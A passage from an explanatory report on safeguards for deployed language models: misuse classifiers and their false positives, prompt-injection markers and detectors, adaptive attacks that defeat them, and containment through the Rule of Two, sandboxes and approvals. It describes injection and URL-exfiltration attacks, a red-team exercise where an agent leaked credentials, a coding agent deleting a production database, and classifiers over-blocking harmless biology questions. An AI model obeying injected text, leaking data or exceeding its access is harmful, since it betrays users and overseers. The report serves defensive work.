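A bounty's results also reflect only the people who take part. No participant found a jailbreak that made the two-stage cascade answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools. Organisations worried about well-resourced attackers should give this finding more weight than the rate in the table.

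### Why most flags are false

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges and 10 of them are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of dangerous exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest.

- Real flags: 95% of 10, so 9 or 10.
- False flags: 0.05% of 999,990, so about 500.

Fewer than 2% of the flagged exchanges are dangerous, although the classifier is right about more than 99.9% of all exchanges. Harmless exchanges are so much more common than dangerous ones that even a tiny error rate on them produces most of the flags. Catching all 10 dangerous exchanges would hardly change that percentage. For half the flagged exchanges to be dangerous, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%.

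Blocking can still make sense at these rates when the danger is a weapon that could kill many people, because it inconveniences one user in every 2,000 harmless exchanges and stops nearly all the dangerous ones. It would not be worthwhile for mildly rude language. A single flag can justify withholding an answer, but it is not good evidence about the person who asked, and suspending an account because of it would be wrong about 98% of the time.

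A probe that sends 5.5% of traffic onward would flag 55,000 of the million exchanges. Refusing them all would make the service unpleasant to use, and people couldn't read that many, so a cascade passes them to another classifier, which can reduce them to about 500 within seconds.

Even 500 flags may be too many for people to review, since at five minutes each they would take about 42 hours. A service with 100 million exchanges a day would need more than 500 full-time reviewers. It can instead send reviewers the accounts with repeated flags, but false flags also recur on the same accounts. A toxicology student may trigger the classifier every day, so reviewers need to see enough of the conversation to tell the student from an attacker.

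### Who bears the false positives

Refusals cluster in certain subjects, which an average over all traffic hides. Someone who uses a model for recipes and emails may never trigger the filter, while a biologist may trigger it every hour. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries, because it judged that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic deliberately set an extremely wide "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone.

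In August Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with expert advice, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related interventions fell by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms and lab results now get through, but the classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development.

After a block on Fable 5, the software sends the user's request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The user still gets an answer after a false positive, though of somewhat lower quality, which makes a wide margin easier to tolerate. This only works if the weaker model can't give dangerous help itself.

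Training a classifier to block a new attack can also increase false positives. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though safeguards still intervened more often than on Opus 5.

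The margin also complicates claims about jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets past the classifier may produce only harmless content that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. Anthropic counts this as a minor jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have broken the safeguards and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak.

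### What other providers disclose

Google uses probes in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. An experimental cascade uses the probe's verdict when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the remaining prompts to a full language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

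The researchers also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. If a probe averages its scores over a long document, a short harmful passage hardly affects the result. One of their designs takes the highest score instead, which helped.

Anthropic argues that a model's activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. However, Kramár and colleagues at Google report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat the defence. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the Google probes read only the request and cover a different field. Still, the Google result makes it unsafe to assume that a probe is robust merely because it reads the model's internal state.

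According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 system cards describe a cascade of classifiers. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and one that uses more compute then examines those that do. In November 2026 OpenAI published work on training probes. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, compare OpenAI's probe design with others, including their own probe for Reflection AI's Beam model.

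A buyer can't rank the providers from these publications because each provider reports a different measure. Anthropic reports vulnerabilities per thousand queries, Google reports a weighted combination of false alarms and misses, and Reflection AI reports the share of harmful passages it detects. Ranking them would require testing each provider's system with the same attacks, as FAR.AI did in its comparison.

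### What a deployer can use

Provider-run filters need no work from the deployer, but they cover a narrow set of harms. The published list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block includes ransomware, other malware and sabotage of power or water systems. Anthropic excludes non-technical fraud, web scraping and cryptocurrency wallet theft from their scope, though separate classifiers cover some of these. It does not try to stop users from extracting Claude's system prompt. A bank cannot rely on these filters to stop its chatbot from helping with scams or giving investment advice.

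For such harms, a deployer can run a guard model, a language model that classifies requests and answers according to a written policy. Meta released Llama Guard, an early open guard model, in 2023. A deployer can also write its own policy and put it in the prompt of a general open model. Alfano and colleagues compared this approach with their specialised probe on cyber misuse, setting both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set.

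| Measure | Specialised probe | Kimi K3 with a written policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmful single requests detected | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Harmless single requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe was much better at locating the harmful part of a long session, which matters if the software has to interrupt an agent before its next action. The prompted model was nearly as good at deciding whether a session or a single request was harmful, and it raised fewer false alarms on single requests and ordinary coding. The test of passages and sessions favoured the probe because its training data came from the same sources and automated labelling. A policy in a prompt is therefore a reasonable start for a chatbot that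 answers short questions. It is also easy to change, whereas changing the probe's policy requires retraining.

The prompted model costs more to run than a probe. Kramár and colleagues note that using a model as capable as the one it guards to check every exchange could double running costs. Probes can still slow the system. When Alfano and colleagues ran a probe on the same processors as the model, with 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but required five processors instead of four.

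Only organisations that run a model on their own machines, or whose provider exposes the activations, can add a probe. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) offers an open-source library for this. If a probe doesn't respond in time, the operator can set the library to let the answer continue without the probe's protection ("fail-open") or to stop the answer, which interrupts the service ("fail-closed").

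A probe's weights also fit one particular model. If a deployer fine-tunes that model or installs an update, the activations may change and the old weights may no longer work. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that earlier research had not systematically tested whether this happens. A deployer should therefore retest the probe after every update.

Deployers should set any classifier's threshold using their own traffic. At the same threshold, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions in their synthetic data but 6.9% in data from real use. A pharmacy's chatbot will receive many more innocent questions about lethal doses than a travel agent's, so a threshold that suits one could make the other useless.

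A content classifier does little, at any threshold, to stop injections like the stranger's request for the March invoices, because the request contains nothing that a content policy would forbid.

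## Can injected instructions be detected or marked before the model obeys them?

Developers can mark outside text so that the model is less likely to treat it as a command, or they can screen it and remove anything that looks like an injection. Both are easy to add to an existing product and stop many known attacks, but neither reliably stops an attacker who adapts to it.

### Marking outside content

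The simplest way to mark an email or web page is to put a delimiter, such as a symbol or an XML tag (a label in angle brackets), before and after it. The system prompt then includes an instruction not to obey anything between the delimiters. David C notes that even XML tags can help.

Microsoft's researchers extended this idea into a set of techniques called spotlighting. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three versions:

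- Delimiting marks only the beginning and end of the passage.
- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so every part of the passage carries the mark.
- Encoding converts the passage into a format such as base64, which looks like a string of random letters and digits but which a capable model can read directly.

The researchers wrote 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them with no defence, it obeyed roughly 50 to 60% of the time. A warning in the system prompt made little difference. Delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, so the researchers recommend it only for more capable models.

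The models date from 2023, and the attack was crude, since a summarising tool should not need to reply with one keyword. A realistic injection would be harder to resist because it could request something that is often legitimate, such as asking an email assistant to forward an invoice.

Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiters alone, because an attacker who learns them can copy them. They suggest choosing a new random marker for each request. If the marker has k characters from a set of N, an attacker has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing it. For five characters from a set of 30, the chance is 1 in 24.3 million.

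A random marker is hard to forge, but the model can still ignore it. Hines and colleagues compare the problem to one in early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the conversation but at different frequencies. This prevented accidental interference, but people learned to imitate the tones to make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, but current LLMs have no separate channel for instructions.

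Datamarking can also nearly double the number of tokens in a document, because it inserts a marker between each word and the next. Telling the model never to obey marked text suits a summarising tool better than an assistant whose owner wants it to act on a colleague's email.

Developers can also repeat the user's request after the outside content, a technique called prompt sandwiching. This is meant to counter injections that distract the model from its task, so it may do little against one that seems to be part of the task. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching. But their adaptive attacks defeated all 12 published defences they tested, including these two, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

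The position of a warning also matters. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested defences on Gemini 2.0 using attacks developed against an unprotected version. A warning placed after the outside content stopped far more attacks than an explanation of prompt injection, with examples, placed before it. But because the warning told the model not to reveal private information, it could also stop a user from sending a passport number to a travel agent.

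### Why injections are harder to recognise than dangerous content

The request for the March invoices is hostile only because a stranger sent it. To recognise an injection like this, a detector needs the user's request, the identity of the text's author, and information about what that author is allowed to request. The software can usually supply the first and sometimes the second. The third is harder to supply, because an organisation may have no written record of which colleagues may ask for which documents.

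Some instructions in outside text were not written by attackers. Hines and colleagues describe "accidental" injections, in which a model acts on instructions meant for a human reader. For example, a shared document might include a request for readers to send their comments to the author. A detector that flagged every instruction would catch these cases, but it would also block much of an office's ordinary email.

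Companies sell "AI firewalls", which sit between an agent and the outside world and try to separate injections from ordinary content. OpenAI argues that these firewalls usually miss fully developed social-engineering attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, and the firewall often lacks the necessary context. Its example is an email written like routine office correspondence, which worked against ChatGPT in half of the tests. OpenAI doesn't report how many such messages the firewalls caught, so its claim is based on its own experience.

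### Deny-lists and pattern rules

A deny-list blocks text containing phrases known from earlier attacks, such as wording that tells a model to disregard its instructions. It is fast, and staff can see why it blocked something. But it only works if attackers reuse those phrases, and David C warns against deny-lists because there are endless ways to reword an attack.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested keyword and pattern rules and found that they caught only 3.5% of attacks. The rules raised no false alarms on ordinary text, but they flagged 23% of a set of harmless prompts about subjects such as computer security, which share much of their vocabulary with attacks. Such a filter could therefore block a company's own security team more often than most other users.

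Larger sets of rules work better against obvious attacks. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested the pattern rules in prompt-shield, the author's own open-source detector, on 8,276 attacks from three public benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35 to 45% of subtler indirect injections.

Some products also compare new text with a database of past attacks and flag anything similar. This can catch a reworded version of a known attack but not a new kind of attack.

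### What trained detectors catch, and what they block

A trained detector is a classifier, usually a small language model, fine-tuned on examples of injections and harmless text. In an agent, the detector can check each tool output before it enters the prompt. The software can then discard a flagged output or stop and ask a person.

Microsoft sells a detector called Prompt Shields, which it trained on known injection techniques in several languages and updates as new techniques appear. It has since added spotlighting to Prompt Shields.

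*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examined how 15 detectors would behave inside an agent. The simulated tasks came from AgentDojo, which covers office work, travel and banking, and τ-bench, which covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Software first replayed the tool calls that solve each task, with no model involved and no attacks present, so any flag was a false alarm. Liu then planted published attacks, replayed the calls, and labelled any output that had changed as injected. Liu also tested the detectors on emails, tables and code from a third benchmark, BIPIA.

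The table shows seven of the detectors. The false-alarm column uses each detector's default threshold. The detection columns use a threshold at which the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts.

| Detector | AgentDojo tasks blocked by false alarms | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
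| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo, largely because its training data included more than 1,100 BIPIA examples. Horizon-Labs, which led on both agent benchmarks, was trained on other attacks hidden in documents and tool outputs.

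Training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect the attack when the surrounding text was different. Its training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs that carried these attacks and 56% of those with attacks that were not in its training data.

False alarms accumulate over a task. AgentDojo's tasks need 3.5 tool outputs on average. If a detector wrongly flags 30% of outputs, and its errors are independent, it will block about 1 − 0.7^3.5, or 71%, of the tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of outputs and blocked 69.1% of tasks. By the same formula, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would block about 40% of tasks that need 50 outputs, so a detector that works well on short tasks may make a long-running agent unusable.

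Some false alarms are easy to prevent. PIGuard gave its maximum score to an output that only confirmed a password change, and the formatting was part of the problem. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs cut PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and hardly changed the share of attacks it caught at the default threshold.

Liu also tested whether seeing the user's request would help models detect injections. Two general models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, judged whether each tool output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. They caught between 54% and 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best specialised detectors. When Liu gave the user's request to Sheltron, a much smaller model, its detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0%, though Sheltron's developers do not document this use. The general models were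 old and small, so a stronger model might use the request better, but it would cost more to run on every output.

Detectors can score very well overall and still block many legitimate requests. Shire and Kim trained one that scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. It blocked 31% of the harmless prompts about security and related subjects that they took from public collections. Changing the threshold could not solve this, because the detector was confident about most of its mistakes. Adding similar harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written, but many remained on the public ones. The false alarm rate would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where few people discuss prompts and security.

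Other 2026 results vary just as widely. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested models that give a quick verdict without reasoning. Three of the five larger models caught between 96% and 99% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, while a small one missed 89% at its default threshold. The 1% rate is very imprecise because the test had only 150 harmless prompts, so it represents one or two false alarms. The study also found that one guard's detection rate fell to 55% because the software treated any answer that was cut short as "harmless".

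*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested a widely available filter, LLM Guard, on a set that included harmless prompts with hostile-sounding language. At a 1% false-positive rate, the filter caught no attacks.

Injections are also harder to detect when a web agent sees only a picture of the page, because a detector that looks at the same picture cannot tell where a button leads. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on 360 pages based on ten real websites. It covered 10 defence setups for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. The defences included content detectors, warnings in the prompt, and guards that compare each action with the user's task. Adaptive attacks achieved their final goal, such as making the agent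 enter login details or download a file, about 92% of the time on average for both kinds of agent.

### The case for imperfect filters

Many attackers will not adapt to a particular organisation's defences. An attacker might, for example, plant the same text on thousands of web pages and hope that a few badly protected agents read it. The two best detectors in Liu's test caught more than 70% of ready-made attacks on both agent benchmarks and raised very few false alarms. Even Nasr and colleagues, who defeated every detector they tested, consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. A deployer can also add a detector without retraining or replacing the model.

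A filter makes a tailored attack more expensive, but perhaps not by enough to matter. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that a highly successful automated attack on an unprotected Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to develop. Even if a filter multiplied this cost by ten, it would stay below $100, and the attacker could use the same attack against many people.

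Filters can also warn an organisation that someone is attacking it. Microsoft (2025) sends alerts from Prompt Shields to the same system that security staff use for other threats, so that staff can connect a suspicious email with other signs of an attack. If the software discards flagged text without sending an alert, the organisation loses this information.

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance recommend injection filters, but describe input controls as a partial mitigation and advise against relying on any single mechanism. They also advise prioritising the review of cases where a safeguard was triggered. Microsoft likewise assumes that some injections will get past its filters, and designs its products to limit what those injections can do.

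David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk. A buyer can ask what data the supplier used for training and whether it resembles the content the agent will read.

The buyer should then run the detector on the agent's own harmless tool outputs and count how many tasks it would block. This test requires no attacks, and its result is likely to be more dependable than a published detection score. In Liu's study, detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to raise many on the other, but how detectors ranked at catching attacks on one benchmark was a poor predictor of how they ranked on the other.

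## What should a model be allowed to do on its own when it reads untrusted content?

Training and filters make it less likely that untrusted text will take control of an agent. If an attack does succeed, the damage depends on which files, tools and network connections the agent can use. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls this potential damage the "blast radius". The blast radius has grown as agents have gained more access, even though attacks have become less likely to succeed. OpenAI tries to prevent manipulation and also designs its systems to limit the harm a manipulated agent can do.

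In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar compares this to a change in corporate security about a decade ago, when teams stopped trying to keep out all malware, assumed that some would get in, and concentrated on containing it. McKerchar notes that the best-known thefts through indirect injection are still researchers' demonstrations, but also cites a Google study of public web pages, which found that malicious injection attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

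### No more power than the author of the text

Under least privilege, a model's permissions have to depend on what it has just read as well as on its task. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to those of that party.

In the recruitment example, a candidate can submit a CV but can't read other people's applications or book an interview, so under the rule the model can't do either while the CV is in its prompt. It can still return a score for the software to record. If a prompt contains text from several people, the model would presumably be limited to the privileges of the least trusted person.

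The rule also stops the stranger who asks for the March invoices. The stranger has no right to read them, so an assistant that has opened the stranger's email can't fetch them. But under the same rule, the assistant can't check its owner's calendar before replying to a new customer, which is the kind of help people want.

Many organisations give agents far more access than the task requires. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies cite a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also warn against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer valid. They generally advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which would seem to exclude an assistant with access to a whole mailbox.

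### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identified three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: reading private data, taking in text that an attacker could have written, and sending information out. Each is useful, and many products need at least two.

People can easily give a model private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, all without meaning to. A mailbox contains both private data and text from strangers, and most email tools can also send. Users often connect tools from different makers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving tools to agents, and no single maker is responsible for the combination. People also easily overlook ways to send information out, because a request for a web page or an image can carry data to whoever runs the site.

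Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft. Willison considers the outgoing channel the easiest to remove without making the system much less useful, and most makers whose products had such leaks fixed them this way. He rejects a filter that catches 99% of attacks as a substitute, because an attacker will keep looking for the other 1%.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A manipulated agent can also do harm without stealing anything, for example by deleting files or approving a payment. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases as well. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties:

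- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a database record. A new session starts with an empty prompt, without text from the previous one. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, Meta says it should not act without supervision by a person or some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

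Meta's main example is a hypothetical email assistant that summarises new messages, searches the inbox for context and sends replies. If the assistant has all three properties, a spam email could make it collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. The table shows how each permitted pair of properties prevents this.

| Properties kept | How the assistant works | Why the theft fails | What the owner gives up |
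|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | The spam email never enters the prompt | Help with messages from new customers and other strangers |
| A and C | It reads any mail and can send, but has no private data, as in a test environment | There is nothing private to steal | Replies that draw on earlier correspondence |
| A and B | It reads everything, but sends only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft | The stolen data cannot reach the attacker | Automatic replies to strangers, and the time spent checking drafts |

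An assistant that keeps B and C is only as safe as its list of trusted senders. An attacker who takes over a friend's account could still reach it, and a friend could forward hostile text in good faith. An assistant that keeps A and C is safe mainly because it can no longer do most of what it was meant to do.

Keeping A and B is probably the most practical choice for someone who deals with the public. But its two variants, a list of trusted recipients and a check of each draft by the owner, offer different protection. Meta lists phishing messages to the owner's friends as another possible attack. The list would not stop those messages, since the friends are on it. Checking each draft could stop them if the owner reads the drafts carefully.

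Other agents suit other pairs. Meta's example travel assistant keeps A and B, and asks the user before it books anything or pays a deposit. A research agent that browses the web keeps A and C, and runs in a browser with no saved logins. An internal coding agent keeps B and C, and filters material by author. An agent can also switch pairs during a session. For example, it might browse the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The loss must be permanent because the web text is still in its prompt.

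### Can two properties still do harm?

In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because the trifecta had covered only data theft. But he soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe", although this combination can cause harm even without access to private data. He reported that Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

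How serious this objection is depends on what counts as a "sensitive system". Suppose a shop's agent reads messages from strangers and posts to the shop's public social media account. It has no private data, but an attacker could make it post something defamatory. If the account counts as sensitive, the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. But then almost anything worth protecting is sensitive, and A and C are permitted together without supervision only for agents whose actions hardly matter. Organisations therefore need to consider the worst action an agent could take, as well as count its properties.

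The other pairs can fail too. An agent with A and B might give its owner a summary with the wrong account number, and the owner might then pay that account themselves. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent this kind of misinformation. An agent with B and C can do harm without an attacker. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes how Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025. The cause was a configuration that gave the agent write access to live systems during a development task. Meta says that the rule doesn't cover agents' own mistakes and should supplement least privilege, not replace it.

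The rule also applies to the properties an agent has within a single session, but many agents now keep notes between sessions. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in an agent's memory or project files will load again every time the agent starts. An agent that browsed the web on Monday and opens the owner's inbox on Tuesday could therefore have all three properties, even though neither session had all three on its own. McKerchar advises security teams to treat every write to memory as a security event because of this risk.

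Meta admits that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. Designs that separate planning from untrusted data may eventually help with these.

### Tracing data from source to sink

The Rule of Two classifies a whole agent, so it can restrict harmless actions along with dangerous ones. OpenAI uses a more detailed method called source-sink analysis for ChatGPT. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page or an email. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. Designers look for routes from a source to a sink and put a safeguard on each dangerous route.

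With this method, an email assistant could freely read strangers' messages and sort them into folders, but would need a check before it forwarded an attachment. The assistant stays more useful than under the Rule of Two, but the designers have to find every sink, and some are hard to spot.

A web address can contain data as well as a destination, and the site's server usually records the whole address when someone requests it. An attacker can therefore try to steal private information by getting an agent to request an address that contains it. The user may not notice, because software often loads images and link previews in the background.

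OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the company's defence, known as Safe Url. OpenAI considered allowing only well-known sites, but a trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. Safe Url therefore checks the exact address:

1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts records addresses that are public on the web, as a search engine does.
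2. Before the agent loads an address automatically, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent can load it. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain this user's private data.
4. If it is not there, the software tells the agent to try another site, or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation.

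This defence works without detecting the injection. It protects only against leaks through the URL, so a page that passes the check may still contain lies or hostile instructions. Embrace The Red, a security blog that has reported such leaks since 2023, calls the defence a significant improvement in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, but notes that small amounts of data can still escape.

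Rules that software enforces can have gaps. Anthropic limits which addresses Claude can open in ordinary chat, and Willison reported in July 2026 that a researcher had found a gap in those limits, which Anthropic then closed. A gap like this can be fixed by changing the rule, unlike a model's tendency to obey injected text.

### Sandboxes and outbound limits

A sandbox restricts which files a program can open and which network addresses it can reach, regardless of the model's output. Anthropic uses different sandboxes for different users. Claude Code, its coding agent, can read files and write within the project's folder, but the sandbox blocks its network access by default. Claude Cowork, a similar product for office workers, runs code in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer and contains only the folders the user has chosen. The user can make a folder read-only, or allow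 changes but no deletions.

Anthropic chose the stronger barrier for Cowork because most office workers can't judge whether a technical command is safe. A developer can at least read the command before approving it.

An internal exercise in February 2026 showed why Anthropic wants barriers that do not depend on the model. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like routine work. The agent sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had no departure to detect. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defences were to block the outgoing request and prevent the agent from accessing the credentials.

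A deployer needs to know what a sandbox covers. According to Anthropic's documentation, the one built into Claude Code restricts only shell commands, while the program's file tools and any connected MCP servers still run directly on the user's computer. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine covers those too. Even then, the agent can damage any project it can write to and, if it has network access, leak anything it can read.

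Many organisations limit an agent's network access to a list of approved addresses. Such a list can permit more than the organisation intends, because approving an address allows everything the agent can do there, including any uploads the site accepts. Anthropic learned this when outside researchers showed that files could leave Cowork through an approved address. It fixed the problem by checking whose credentials each request carries. Anthropic also noted that its custom software had failed while the standard sandboxing components had held, and it advises others to prefer mature components.

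Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A short list of addresses the agent may contact suits one that updates a single database but would severely limit one that researches suppliers across the web. Cowork's virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from companies' security software, so Anthropic had to give administrators another way to get event logs.

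### Credentials, identities and tools

An attacker who steals a password can keep using it from another computer after the attack ends. Cowork therefore keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine. Inside the virtual machine, it uses a token with reduced permissions that is tied to a single session. Anthropic can revoke this token without affecting the user's own access.

McKerchar recommends that the agent hold no credentials. The agent names the tool it needs, and a separate program adds the password, contacts the service and returns the result. If the agent can still write the rest of the request, a manipulated agent could direct the password to an attacker's server. For the most sensitive systems, the separate program should also set the address and format, so that the agent chooses only the tool and a few values.

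This protects the password but does not prevent misuse of the tool. An agent with permission to cancel orders can still cancel the wrong one. The agent also can't do anything that nobody has built a tool for, so McKerchar suggests starting with the three to five most sensitive connections.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, and to list it in a register. Other systems should refuse any agent that isn't on the register. The organisation can then give an agent fewer permissions than its owner has, and revoke its access without affecting anyone else's. An agent should never be able to change its own permissions. Anthropic still considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions. Inheritance is simpler, but the agent then has authority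 that the author of a hostile document lacks, as Hardy's compiler did.

The agencies also recommend an allow-list of tools that names approved versions. A tool that runs on someone else's server can change after an organisation has approved it, so approval at installation is not enough. They also suggest a standard, neutral format for tool descriptions, because agents tend to choose tools with persuasive ones.

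Spending caps limit losses when the other controls fail. Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits. A cap on each transaction may not be enough. If an agent can refund up to $50 per customer, an attacker with 200 accounts could take $10,000. A daily limit of $1,000 on all refunds would reduce that loss by 90%, but it would also delay honest customers' refunds on busy days.

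### Restricted modes for people at higher risk

Some users would rather lose features than risk a leak. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people such as executives and security staff at prominent organisations. The company says most users do not need it. OpenAI launched it in February for organisations such as companies, schools and healthcare providers, and extended it to personal accounts in June.

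Lockdown Mode mainly limits ChatGPT's ability to send data out. ChatGPT can read stored copies of web pages but can't make live requests to the web. The mode also turns off agent mode, deep research, file downloads and the fetching of images from the web. File uploads and memory still work. In terms of the Rule of Two, ChatGPT keeps its access to untrusted text and private data but loses most of its ability to communicate externally.

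OpenAI acknowledges on its *Lockdown Mode* help page that an injection in an uploaded file can still produce a wrong answer, and it does not guarantee that data can't leak. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and personal users can turn the mode off for a single chat.

In workspaces that an organisation manages, administrators have to choose which connected apps and actions to allow in Lockdown Mode, because it doesn't automatically disable every app. OpenAI advises them to avoid actions that write data, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker could not see the result. For example, editing a document that outsiders can open could reveal information just as an email could.

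Willison approved of the mode because its restrictions do not depend on a model's judgement, but he pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI also labels some features, such as network access in Codex, as "Elevated Risk". The label explains the risk, and the user decides whether to use the feature.

### Which actions need a person's approval

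The Rule of Two, Safe Url and many sandboxes rely on human approval for actions that go beyond their limits. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products and found that 15 asked users to approve actions and 16 let users restrict the agent's scope.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that a person approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. A person should also review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, since an attacker may want to destroy the evidence. McKerchar also recommends approval for any change to the agent's own tools, credentials or network permissions, because the change could give an attacker lasting access from a single injection.

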